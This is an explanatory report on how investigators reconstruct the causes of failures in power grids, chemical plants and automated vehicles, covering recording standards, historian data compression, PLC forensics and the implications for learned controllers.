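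A simulation is of little use for assigning causes unless it matches the recordings. Once it does, engineers can leave out one event or change one setting and see whether the power would have stayed on. They combine the results with operators' testimony, maintenance records and the rules that applied at the time.

### The 2003 blackout and the silent alarms

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The US–Canadian task force that investigated had thousands of time-stamped records, but many of the timestamps were wrong because some computers had logged events late and some clocks were not synchronised to the national time standard. In its 2004 final report, the task force wrote that wider use of synchronised recorders would have made the investigation much faster and easier, and it recommended requiring them.

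Investigators could not have learned from synchronised recorders why the operators had reacted so late. At 14:14, about fifty minutes before the first of three important transmission lines in Ohio sagged into trees, the alarm software at the utility FirstEnergy stopped working. The operators didn't know it had failed, so when their screens showed no alarms, they assumed that the grid was in order.

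GE Energy made the software, and its engineers spent weeks looking for the fault. Kevin Poulsen reported for the news site SecurityFocus in 2004 that they found it by adding delays to slow the program down while feeding it alarms. The fault occurred when two processes wrote to the same data structure at the same moment, which corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. Engineers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process writes first. In normal operation, it could happen only within a window of milliseconds, and the program had run for years at many utilities without anyone noticing the problem.

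This was a kind of replay, and it worked because GE Energy had the program and could run it as often as it liked. The exact original timing was lost, so the engineers had to search for a timing that reproduced the failure.

### Solar plants that disconnected themselves

On 16 August 2016, smoke and flames from the Blue Cut Fire in southern California caused short circuits on high-voltage lines. The grid's protection cleared these faults within a few cycles, as it should. But in the largest of the day's disturbances, solar plants reduced their output by nearly 1,200 megawatts, even though the faults had not disconnected any of them. The plants' inverters, which turn the panels' direct current into alternating current, had stopped feeding the grid because their own software was programmed to stop them.

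NERC and its western regional counterpart traced about 700 megawatts of the loss to false frequency readings. An inverter calculates the frequency from the shape of the voltage wave, which the faults briefly distorted. Some inverters calculated a frequency below 57 hertz and tripped at once, although the true frequency stayed close to 60. Most of the remaining loss came from inverters set to stop supplying current whenever the voltage fell below about 90 percent of its nominal value.

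The false frequency is much like the frozen voltage in the invented battery case. A perfect recording of the grid would have shown 60 hertz and a plant that tripped for no visible reason. To explain the trip, someone had to find out what frequency the inverter had calculated, and how. The manufacturers could help because engineers had written the calculation and the 57-hertz limit, whereas a learned policy would have had no such limit to look up.

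Similar losses followed near Odessa, Texas. On 9 May 2021, after a fault at a gas-fired plant, solar plants cut their output by about 1,100 megawatts, out of a total loss of 1,340. On 4 June 2022, solar plants lost 1,711 megawatts, out of a total of 2,555 that included losses at conventional generators. pv magazine (2022) reported that more than 100 large solar plants and many small ones in California also shed output during grid faults in spring and summer 2021.

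The inverters in these events tripped for reasons including excessive voltage, excessive current and loss of synchronism with the grid. Investigators could often identify the reason from the inverter's fault code, a short label for the protective function that acted. But NERC writes that all the analyses, from Blue Cut to Odessa, found plants with too little monitoring data to explain their responses. Most of the plants had no obligation to record more. The reports therefore recommended high-speed recordings from the plant and from individual inverters, complete fault codes, and SCADA data every second.

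### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. Two weeks later, ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up an expert panel under European rules. Experts from unaffected Austrian and Hungarian grid operators led the panel. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the panel first collected data and published a factual report in October 2025, then analysed the causes for a final report in March 2026. heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations* reports that more than 75 experts took part in the investigation, which drew on over 300 gigabytes of data.

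The panel could reconstruct the main sequence of events closely. According to POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, voltages in Spain began to rise at 12:32:00, while large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) gives the times and sizes of the three main groups of trips that followed.

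| Time | Loss | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW | Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW | Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW | Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Sevilla and Cáceres |
| 12:33:19 | – | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | – | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

Excess voltage drove the cascade. A plant can lower the voltage around it by absorbing reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that swings back and forth without doing net work. Renewable plants in Spain ran at a fixed power factor, which means that the reactive power *Q* they absorbed was always the same fraction of their output *P*:

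$$Q = kP.$$

If *k* is 0.2, for example, a cut of 500 megawatts in output also removes 100 megavars of absorption, and the voltage rises. The higher voltage trips other plants, which then stop absorbing reactive power too. Because the rule is simple, investigators could work out how such a plant had contributed from its output alone. They could not have done this with a learned policy that set *Q* from dozens of inputs. The panel recommends that plants respond actively to voltage instead of following the fixed ratio. This is sensible, and a conventional controller can do it, but it will make a plant's behaviour harder to infer from the outside.

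The panel used simulations to test what might have prevented the collapse. Larger reserves of reactive power could have stopped it. More inertia, the resistance to frequency changes that heavy spinning generators provide, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe. Recordings alone could not have shown this, and the finding was important because some commentators had blamed a lack of inertia.

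An earlier disturbance that day also involved controllers. Shortly after 12:03, power in the Iberian grid oscillated at 0.63 hertz for several minutes, and the panel traced the oscillation to the control of power converters in one area of southern Spain. Continuous recordings are well suited to finding the source of an oscillation because they show where it is strongest and which equipment starts oscillating first. To find the exact cause inside a converter, investigators also need its control software and settings.

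WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying it could not identify why some generating units had tripped before the blackout, because the fault recordings were missing or had never existed. All the owners concerned said they had not provided the information because they lacked fault records. The panel also warned that its sequence of events might omit some trips and that some clocks were too inaccurate to establish the order of events. The unexplained losses included 208 megawatts of smaller wind and solar units that either ramped down quickly or disconnected.

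Rooftop solar was even harder to investigate because, as pv magazine reports, distribution companies had no production data from generators below 1 megawatt. Two inverter manufacturers volunteered combined data from their devices, which showed that small systems tripped as the voltage on the main grid rose. This is good evidence that rooftop systems contributed, but it gives only a rough idea of how much.

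Part of the difficulty was getting data. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that Portugal and France supplied theirs promptly, but that the panel struggled to get high-quality data from several Spanish distribution and generating companies. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, describes its store of operating data as a "black box" containing millions of data points, but it can't contain a fault record that a solar plant never made. S&P Global also reported that measuring equipment failed when the power went out, so a recorder needs its own battery.

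Paul McArdle, who runs WattClarity, an Australian site on electricity markets, wonders how complete the panel's account of the causes can be with these gaps. The finding that excess voltage drove the cascade looks secure, because it rests on many voltage recordings and on simulation. The gaps matter more for judging individual plants. Some plants were set to trip at a lower voltage than the rules allowed. Without a recording from the plant, investigators may not be able to tell whether it tripped too early or its local voltage had passed the limit. Courts and regulators may have to assign liability, which the panel did not set out to do.

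The panel recommends a permanent data-sharing system, so that investigators don't have to negotiate access after each event. It also recommends regular drills to ensure that companies can deliver standardised forensic data within 24 hours, and a standard procedure for saving a common model of the European grid immediately after a major event.

### Data centres that switched to their own power

Large consumers can cause the same kind of disturbance as solar plants. According to the American Public Power Association, a fault on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia, in PJM's area, led customers' equipment to disconnect about 1,500 megawatts at once on 10 July 2024, which the grid's operators had not anticipated. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* warns that data centres and cryptocurrency mines can disconnect in large numbers during faults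 that the grid clears normally.

The cause was control logic that NERC calls "3 strikes you're out". A data centre's backup power system keeps the computers on grid power through one or two voltage dips. If it counts three within about a minute, it moves the computers to backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. In 2024, automatic equipment kept trying to restore a line that had a permanent fault, which produced six dips in 82 seconds. NERC (2025) therefore advised grid companies to consider such losses of demand when they set up this automatic reclosing.

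The counter is a simple example of internal memory. Two data centres can receive the same dip and respond differently if one has already counted two earlier dips. A fault record of the final dip alone would not explain the difference. Investigators also need the rule and either the counter's value or a record of every dip in the preceding minute. They could learn the rule from the data centres' owners because it is short enough to state in a sentence, but NERC (2025) still listed wider awareness of the logic among its next steps months after the event.

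A similar loss of about 1.5 gigawatts followed on 17 February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) put the 2026 loss at 3 gigawatts. Two days later, *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) put it at 3.8 gigawatts and called it the largest such event in PJM's history. PJM (2026) puts it at nearly 4 gigawatts. PJM quoted Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, as saying of the data centres that "we feel they are disconnecting too early". PJM brought supply and demand back into balance, within its limits, in nine minutes.

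A data centre's computers kept running during the disturbance, so its own logs may show only a successful switch to backup power. Investigators of learned controllers can face the same problem. A policy trained to protect one building can succeed and still harm the grid, and neither the building's alarms nor the policy's measure of success will flag the event as unusual.

In September 2026, PJM proposed requiring data centres to stay connected during normally cleared faults. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that PJM and NERC sent separate proposals to FERC, the federal energy regulator, in November.

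### NERC's event analysis process

Most disturbances are too small for a special panel, so NERC has a standing process for them. The affected company assigns the event to one of five severity categories and sends a brief report, normally within ten business days. For more serious events, it also submits a full analysis, including the sequence of events and the causes. NERC and its regional counterparts review the work, ask for more data if needed, and assign standard cause codes so they can compare events across companies. They keep the process separate from enforcement so that companies have less reason to hide mistakes.

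NERC then publishes anonymous "lessons learned". Its *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* includes one about the loss of 540 megawatts of wind power in a common type of event. According to NERC, such losses recur because of incorrect protection settings, badly maintained backup supplies, and earlier trips whose causes nobody had identified. An unexplained trip may do little harm by itself, but the fault that caused it is still there in the next disturbance.

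The timetable also affects which records survive. Ten business days is about two weeks, so if investigators realise they need a neighbouring plant's recordings only when they read the brief report, some recorders will already have overwritten them.

### What PRC-002 and PRC-028-1 require

Two NERC standards govern these recorders. PRC-002 covers selected major substations and large generators and is meant for widespread disturbances. In the solar events, a small fault became a large disturbance because of how plants not covered by PRC-002 responded. NERC therefore wrote a separate standard, PRC-028-1, for inverter-based resources, which include wind, solar and battery plants. Its board adopted the standard in October 2024, and the implementation plan phases in the requirements until 2030.

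NERC's PRC-028-1, *Disturbance Monitoring and Reporting Requirements for Inverter-Based Resources*, applies to plants in the bulk electric system and to smaller plants with a combined capacity of at least 20 megavolt-amperes (roughly 20 megawatts) connected at 60 kilovolts or more. It is stricter than PRC-002 on almost every point.

| | PRC-002 | PRC-028-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fault recording rate | 16 samples per cycle | 64 samples per cycle |
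| Length of fault record | 30 cycles (half a second) | 2 seconds |
| Continuous recording | 30 values a second | 60 values a second |
| Clock accuracy | ±2 milliseconds | ±1 millisecond; ±100 for individual inverters and turbines |
| Data stay retrievable for | 10 days | 20 days |
| Delivery after a request | 30 days | 15 days |

All times must follow Coordinated Universal Time, and files must use common formats and naming rules, which saves investigators a good deal of work. The 20-day retention period includes the day of the recording. NERC considers a longer period expensive and unnecessary, arguing that requests go out quickly after a major event. The Iberian case suggests that 20 days is rather tight. The European panel first met on 12 May, the fifteenth day counted this way, so recorders that kept data for only 10 days could have overwritten the evidence before then.

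The standard also allows some data to be missing. Inverters already running when it took effect have to record fault codes and alarms only if they are already able to. If the manufacturer has gone out of business and the owner can't find out what an inverter is able to record, the owner need not supply the data. After a recorder fails, the owner has 90 days to repair it or submit a plan for doing so. Owners must keep evidence of compliance for three years, but that evidence can consist of drawings and equipment specifications, so the requirement does not guarantee three years of recordings.

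### What a controller's software leaves behind

Neither PRC-002 nor PRC-028-1 requires a record of a controller's inputs, commands, internal memory or software version. Fault recorders and continuous recorders capture electrical quantities at transformers and feeders, and sequence-of-events recorders capture the positions of breakers. The record shows only the effect of a command from the plant's central controller to an inverter, unless the owner keeps the command itself in SCADA or a historian. Separate cybersecurity standards, CIP-007 and CIP-010, cover the logs and software configurations of some control systems.

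PRC-028-1 comes closest to recording what happens inside a controller through the data it requires from individual inverters. When an inverter trips or rides through a disturbance, the owner must have all its fault codes and alarms, and a record of whether it was in a special mode for high or low voltage or frequency. These are all results of the software's calculations. An overvoltage code is useful if investigators know the limit, but it doesn't include the voltage that the inverter calculated. Manufacturers also use different codes, and NERC did not try to standardise them.

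FERC agreed with NERC's finding that a lack of high-speed data from inverters and plant controllers had hindered investigations, and ordered NERC to address it. NERC responded mainly by requiring recorders on the feeders that collect the output of many inverters, so investigators see the combined response of a group. NERC describes its lighter requirement for individual inverters as part of a "first version", so later versions may go further.

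The looser clocks on individual inverters can also leave the order of events uncertain. The standard includes a sample log in which an inverter at one plant trips at 23:58:57.214 and an inverter at another enters undervoltage mode at 23:58:57.217. Each clock may be off by 100 milliseconds, so the order would be certain only if the recorded times were more than 200 milliseconds apart. NERC notes that a plant's central controller can issue a new command within 40 milliseconds and that an inverter can decide to trip in under 10. The controller could therefore issue five commands within those 200 milliseconds, and an investigator may be unable to tell from the log whether an inverter tripped before or after a particular command.

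The invented grid battery, at 2 megawatts on a local feeder, would be too small for PRC-028-1 to cover. If the same policy ran a 50-megawatt battery on the transmission grid, the continuous recorder would show the true voltage climbing to 106 percent, then the discharge and the trip. The fault record might start only two cycles, or 33 milliseconds, before its trigger, but the meter would have failed almost four minutes earlier. An investigator would have a good record of the true voltage but no record of the 96 percent reading on which the policy acted.

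A plant owner could close part of this gap without waiting for a new rule. Each entry in the standard's log format has a date, time, plant, device and state, and NERC accepts changes of operating mode as states. The owner could log each change of model version in the same format, with the hash of the model file, using the clock that already timestamps breaker events. The policy's inputs would need a separate log, but if it used the same clock, investigators could compare each input with the voltage that the grid's recorders measured at that moment.

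## Accident investigations in process plants and the records of industrial control systems

No American rule comparable to PRC-028-1 specifies what the control system of a chemical plant or refinery must record. After an explosion, investigators work with whatever data the plant kept for its own purposes, and the blast may have destroyed the device needed to interpret them. They fill the gaps by testing instruments, checking one measurement against another and interviewing the people who were there. Most of these methods would work just as well if a learned policy had been controlling the plant.

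### How an investigation proceeds

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigates accidental chemical releases that kill or seriously injure people or cause substantial damage. It is an independent agency that does not issue fines, and the law bars the use of its conclusions in lawsuits for damages. Companies investigate most smaller incidents themselves.

Investigators collect evidence first because some of it disappears quickly. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' guide *The ChE as Sherlock Holmes* advises companies to take samples, isolate failed equipment, photograph the positions of valves and switches, download control-system data and collect the paperwork on recent changes. ABS Group's *RCA/Investigation General Plan* (2015), a consultancy's template, calls for immediate collection of at least the last 24 hours of computer logs and the contents of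 local recorders such as PLCs. Its companion, *Investigation Data Needs Checklist* (2015), adds PLC setpoints and software logic. Witnesses' memories also change. According to FBT Gibbons' *What to Expect When the Chemical Safety Board Shows Up*, a law firm's guide, CSB investigators interview key witnesses as soon as they can after arriving, and can compel those who refuse.

Investigators then test the surviving equipment and work out the causes. CSB's *Board Order 040* (2017) requires a formal causal analysis, such as a logic tree or an AcciMap. To build a logic tree, investigators start from the accident and identify at each branch what must have happened for the event above it to occur. They strike out the branches that the evidence contradicts. An AcciMap arranges causes in layers, from the equipment up to managers and regulators.

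### Texas City: a reading that fell while the tower filled

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) draws on 370 interviews, more than 30,000 documents and control-system data from five years of earlier startups. That morning, operators were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower and pumped flammable liquid into it for over three hours without letting any out. The level transmitter measured only a five-foot span near the bottom, and its readings drifted downwards as the tower filled.

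| Time | Transmitter reading | Level the reading implied | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night shift | 99% | 8.95 ft | 13.3 ft |
| 11:16 | 93% | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 | 88% | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
| 12:42 | 80% | 8.0 ft | 140 ft |
| 13:04 | 78% | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

Ten minutes after the last of these readings, liquid spilled over the top and the relief valves opened. The vapour ignited at 13:20.

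The transmitter had not broken. It measured the level by the buoyancy of a submerged body, which depends on the density of the liquid as well as its depth. Once the liquid covered the body completely, a further rise added no buoyancy, and only density could move the reading. The CSB took the transmitter to a workshop and submerged it in three liquids of different density. From these tests, it calculated that a flooded transmitter would read 100 percent at a specific gravity (density relative to water) of 0.705. The reading *R* was roughly proportional to the specific gravity ρ:

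$$R \approx 100\% \times \frac{\rho}{0.705}.$$

Heating had reduced the liquid's specific gravity to about 0.55, at which the transmitter would read 78 percent, the value the operators saw. The data sheet for calibrating the transmitter dated from 1975, when the tower was used for a different process, and the technicians who calibrated it did not normally receive the sheet.

To replay a learned policy's decision in that control room, investigators would need the false reading of 78 percent. To explain the accident, they would also need the actual level of 158 feet, which no instrument measured. Investigators calculated what the level had been during the night shift from the amounts that had flowed in and out. They also found that the operator's screen showed the product leaving the unit but not the liquid entering it. A record of what the screen displayed is the human operator's equivalent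 of a controller's retained inputs. It helps show whether the operator could have made a better decision with the information available.

The paperwork was less reliable than the transmitter. A supervisor had initialled the startup procedure to confirm that alarms and instruments had been checked, but technicians had not made most of the checks. Work orders for a high-level alarm were marked as closed in the maintenance files, although maintenance workers said nobody had successfully repaired it. Investigators have the same reason to be cautious about a signed form stating that a plant runs version 12 of a model.

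### Louisville: a valve that did not obey

A reactor explosion killed two employees at a caramel-colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky, on 12 November 2024. A record of the controller's commands to a vent valve survived, but there was no record of what the valve did. According to CSB's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026), a PLC was holding the reactor at 12 psi by adjusting the valve. At 14:39 the valve closed without a command. The PLC signalled it to open fully a minute later, but it stayed shut, and the reactor ruptured at 14:57.

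The CSB inferred the valve's position from other evidence, which is convincing when taken together. Gas from the reactor normally flowed to a scrubber, which cleans it. When the valve stopped adjusting, the scrubber's temperature fell and its pressure steadied, which suggests that hot vapour had stopped arriving. Surveillance video shows a technician trying to turn the valve with a wrench, and the wrench's angle indicates that the valve was closed. Investigators later recovered the valve, which was still shut.

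Investigators could not find out why the valve had closed. Its positioner, which converts the PLC's signal into air pressure, was never found in the debris, and the plant's records did not include the air pressure supplied to the valve. When investigators tested the nearly identical valve assembly from the neighbouring reactor, it opened in all five trials once the air pressure dropped below 32 to 34 psi. An undersized design is therefore unlikely, but several faults in the valve that failed remain possible.

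Operators had added water earlier than the instructions specified, and the CSB used the process data to check whether this had caused the accident. The company had not clearly documented which product each reactor made each day, so the CSB searched the data for batches with the same ingredients and setpoints as the accident batch. It found six. All had similar early additions of water and none had the abnormal temperature or pressure, so the CSB concluded that the water had not caused the accident. Investigators can likewise compare a learned controller's harmful decision with its earlier decisions on similar inputs, if the plant kept records of them.

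### Alarm logs

Alarm logs record which alarms a control system raised and often which ones operators silenced. CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) uses them to reconstruct conditions in an Ohio control room on 20 September 2022, before a fire that killed two brothers. In the 75 minutes before the fire, the system raised 765 alarms from 203 measuring points. Chemistry World reports more than 3,700 alarms in the preceding 12 hours.

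The most frequent alarm sounded 22 times in one minute. It signaled high flow from one unit into a fuel-gas drum and might have led operators to the source of the liquid that was filling the drum. The CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. An operator had also temporarily hidden two high-level alarms on a tower that was filling with naphtha, a flammable liquid.

Investigators cannot tell from a log what an operator noticed, but they can use it to judge which explanations are more plausible. When an alarm arrives every six seconds on average, inattention is a poor explanation for a missed one. Similarly, if a model gives operators hundreds of recommendations an hour, a log entry showing that the right one appeared on the screen is weak evidence that anyone had time to read it.

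Monthly averages had concealed the danger of alarm floods at the refinery. In most months of 2022, it met the industry's target for alarm rates, which allows alarm floods about one percent of the time, or some seven hours a month, but all seven hours can fall on one shift. The refinery now measures alarm floods daily as well as monthly, according to CSB (2024).

### What the process-safety rules supply

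The main US rule for plants with dangerous chemicals is 29 CFR 1910.119, issued by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The current text, in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, requires an employer to start investigating within 48 hours of any incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release. The employer must keep the investigation report for five years. The report must describe the incident, the factors that contributed to it and any recommendations, but it need not include the underlying data. The rule sets no retention period for historian or alarm data, so an employer could delete the measurements behind a report while still keeping the report.

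The rule's provisions on managing change produce some of the most useful evidence, because an investigator can use the resulting documents to compare a plant with its approved state. Before changing a process's chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, an employer must consider the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who has to authorise it. Workers whose jobs the change affects must receive training before the changed process starts.

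The rule does not mention learned models, so whether retraining counts as a change is open to interpretation. An appendix of non-binding guidance lists "computer program revisions" among changes to equipment, and new parameters alter a controller's behaviour at least as much as many code edits do. The best argument against counting retraining as a change is that the rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification. If the specification requires only that the controller keep the temperature within limits and save steam, every retrained version might qualify for the exemption.

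Retraining a controller should probably count as a change that requires a safety review. Exempting it as a "replacement in kind" whenever the new model meets the same specification would make the exemption far too broad, because two models can both meet a specification and act differently in the one situation that causes an accident. In 1997, the Texas City refinery replaced a corroded vent stack with a narrower one and called it a replacement in kind, although the width affects how flammable vapour disperses. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) thought that change should have had a safety review.

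A policy that retrains every day would then need 365 reviews a year. For minor and well-understood changes, however, the appendix accepts a checklist reviewed by an authorised person. A plant could therefore review the retraining procedure thoroughly once, set limits and acceptance tests, and complete a short checklist for each new version. The rule would not require the plant to keep old model files, so an investigator might have a year of approvals but only the latest model.

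Employers must give investigators the information needed to comply with the rule even if it is a trade secret, though they may ask for a confidentiality agreement. This requirement helps if the employer has the model, but it may not cover a model that a vendor keeps on its own servers.

The rule is also limited to processes that involve listed chemicals above set quantities or large amounts of flammable material. It covers a refrigeration plant with 10,000 pounds of ammonia but excludes many caramel-colouring processes, which is why the CSB recommended wider coverage after the Louisville accident.

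### How a historian can lose the decisive value

Historians show slow changes very well. Warren Forensics' *Interpreting Industrial Incident Data* (2021) describes an investigation that drew on PI, a widely used historian, in which one of the first clues was a graph of temperatures in a distillation column. The temperature on one tray had risen slowly for some time before the incident while the others stayed steady. Historians are more likely to lose brief changes, because many discard readings that add little to the overall curve.

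The simplest method is a deadband. The historian stores a new reading only if it differs from the last stored one by more than a set amount. Swinging-door compression instead looks for straight lines. When a reading arrives, the software draws a line to it from the last stored point. If that line passes within a tolerance *E* of every reading in between, the software can discard them. If it doesn't, the software stores the reading just before the new one and starts again from there. For a last stored value $v_0$ at time $t_0$, the new reading $v_n$ passes the test when

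$$\max_i \frac{v_i - E - v_0}{t_i - t_0} \;\le\; \frac{v_n - v_0}{t_n - t_0} \;\le\; \min_i \frac{v_i + E - v_0}{t_i - t_0},$$

where *i* runs over the readings in between. Each reading can only narrow the range of permitted slopes, like a pair of doors swinging shut.

Suppose a learned policy reads the level of a tank every ten seconds and starts a second pump whenever the level reaches 80.5 percent. The second pump bursts a pipe. Both the deadband and the tolerance are 1 percentage point.

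| Time | Level the policy read | Deadband | Swinging door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 80.0 | stored | stored |
| 10 s | 80.1 | – | – |
| 20 s | 80.7 | – | – |
| 30 s | 80.0 | – | – |
| 40 s | 79.8 | – | – |
| 50 s | 79.6 | – | stored |
| 60 s | 78.8 | stored | not yet decided |

The policy started the pump at 20 seconds because the reading was 80.7. With the deadband, the historian did not store that reading because it was only 0.7 above the last stored value. With the swinging door, a line from the last stored value can slope down by at most 0.015 points per second and still pass close enough to the 80.7 reading. The line to the reading at 50 seconds has a slope of −0.008, which is within the limit. The line to the reading at 60 seconds has a slope of −0.02, which is too steep, so the next value the historian stores is the one at 50 seconds.

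An investigator who asks for the level at 20 seconds gets 80.0 from the first historian, if it carries the last value forward, and 79.84 from the second, which interpolates linearly. With either value, the policy leaves the second pump off. Unlike in the battery example, nobody edited anything, and both historians worked as designed.

Given the tolerance, the true level at 20 seconds must have been within 1 point of 79.84. The investigator can try the values from 78.84 to 80.84 and find that those from 80.5 upwards start the pump. The policy could therefore have issued the recorded command, but the investigator can't show that it actually read such a value. If several inputs were compressed, many different combinations could explain the same command. Turning compression off for the measurements a policy uses, or logging the policy's inputs separately, is easier than reconstructing those inputs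 afterwards.

### Examining a PLC

A PLC repeats a short program many times a second, often for decades. Most models keep little history beyond a small buffer of recent starts, stops and faults, which they overwrite as new ones occur. Timers, counters and intermediate results may be stored in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. The program is often in a format that only the manufacturer's software can read.

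*Recommended Practice*, a 2008 Idaho National Laboratory guide to control-system forensics, warned that these systems may lack adequate data storage and audit functions and that proprietary designs limit the use of modern forensic methods. Investigators still often have to examine a PLC while it runs because, as OT Security Notes' *OT Forensics* (2026) points out, switching it off to copy its memory may stop production or create a hazard.

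Investigators' most powerful method is to compare a copy of the running program with the approved backup. If the approved program stops the feed at a level of 80 percent and the running one stops it at 90, an engineer can see the difference at once and look for a change record that explains it. However, the backup may be out of date if someone made a legitimate repair at night and never filed the new version. The copy may also be inaccurate, because making it relies on the PLC's internal software and the engineer's computer, and an intruder who controls either may be able to hide a change. Partly for this reason, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) advises plants to store logs continuously on a separate system, with hashes that reveal later alterations.

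### Triton: malfunction or tampering?

In August 2017, safety controllers shut down part of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. A safety controller is a separate computer that brings equipment to a safe state when a measurement passes a limit. An unexpected shutdown can mean that the process was in danger, that the controller malfunctioned or that someone tampered with it.

Process measurements can usually show whether there was a real danger, but a malfunction was harder to rule out as the cause of the August shutdown. A similar shutdown had occurred in June. Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the August response, later said that the manufacturer had examined the equipment after the June shutdown and diagnosed a hardware fault. The plant then restarted. The security company FireEye reported in December 2017 that the August shutdown began when redundant processors in the controllers failed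 a check that their program code matched. A fault in the electronics could have produced the same diagnostic message.

Investigators resolved the question with evidence from outside the controller's own diagnostics. They found unauthorised software on the computer engineers used to program the safety controllers, and Schneider Electric, the manufacturer, later confirmed that unauthorised code had been in a controller's memory. FireEye named the malicious software Triton and judged that the intruders had caused the shutdown by accident. The diagnosis in June was reasonable for a single failed device, but it shows the risk of examining only the device. A restart can also erase code, or a learned model, that exists only in the controller's memory.

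With a learned controller, investigators would also have to consider whether the approved model, running on sound hardware, made a bad choice. Comparing the hashes of the approved and running model files would reveal a substitution, but not whether someone had corrupted the training data before the plant approved the model, because the files would still match. To check for that, investigators need the training data and a hash of it recorded at the time of training.

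### Designing a plant so that evidence exists

Forensic readiness means deciding before an accident what evidence to collect and where to keep it. Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues (2023) tested one approach in *Forensic Readiness of Industrial Control Systems Under Stealthy Attacks*. They assumed that a plant cannot collect all its data continuously without slowing its control system. Their software uses a model of the plant to predict whether an undetected attack could soon cause damage, and collects data only when it predicts that one could. It works out from the plant's layout which data the damage would destroy, and weighs the value of saving each item against the burden on the control system.

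In a test on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that control engineers have long used as a benchmark, the method missed no relevant data and disturbed control less than collecting everything did. This is encouraging, but the result depends on the damage predictions being right, because "relevant" meant the data that the predicted damage would put at risk. A learned controller's numeric inputs are small enough to keep in full anyway.

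Using the plant's layout to decide which data to save seems more widely useful. At Louisville, a position sensor on the vent valve would have cost little compared with the reactor. If its readings had gone to a recorder outside the blast area, investigators would have known when the valve moved without studying the angle of a wrench. They might still not have known why it moved unless the positioner had also reported its air pressure and internal faults.

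### What carries over to learned parameters

Investigators can use instrument tests, material balances, interviews and comparisons with earlier operation in the same way no matter what computes the commands. Testing a duplicate is easier with a machine-learned controller, because a copy of the model file is exact and investigators can run it thousands of times without damaging the original. The CSB, by contrast, had to assume that the neighbouring reactor's valve behaved like the one that failed.

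Investigators can compare a learned controller with its approved copy, but they learn less than they would from comparing conventional control logic. If the hashes of the two model files differ, an engineer can list every changed parameter, but the list won't explain what the change did. Retraining may slightly alter all of a million parameters, none of which corresponds to a rule such as "stop the feed at 80 percent". Interviews are limited too, because an engineer who wrote a line of control logic can say what it was for, while one who trained a model can describe its data and reward but not the purpose of a particular parameter.

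Investigators therefore have to study the model's behaviour instead of reading its logic. For the pump policy, they could hold the other inputs fixed, raise the level in steps of 0.1, and find within seconds that the second pump starts at 80.5. For a policy with 500 inputs, trying every combination of ten values per input would take 10<sup>500</sup> runs, so investigators have to choose a few inputs to vary. If a workshop test shows that the level transmitter is faulty, they have good reason to start with the level.

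## Crash investigations of automated vehicles

Most public investigations of learned software that controls machines concern cars. An automated car's perception software turns camera, radar and laser measurements into a list of nearby objects, usually with models learned from data. Other code then plans the car's movements and limits its braking, much as a safety layer limits a policy in a plant. After a serious crash, investigators can sometimes publish the software's output for each tenth of a second, which is far more than the grid and plant investigations could establish about a controller. They have relied heavily on manufacturers' help to do so.

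### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's logs to reconstruct how the software had classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
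|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

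The software needed an object's earlier positions to predict its path, because a single position gives neither speed nor direction. Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the earlier positions and started again, so it treated Herzberg as a stationary object or as traffic in the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, Uber's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

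The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the safety driver time to take over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because it was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent a collision altogether. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

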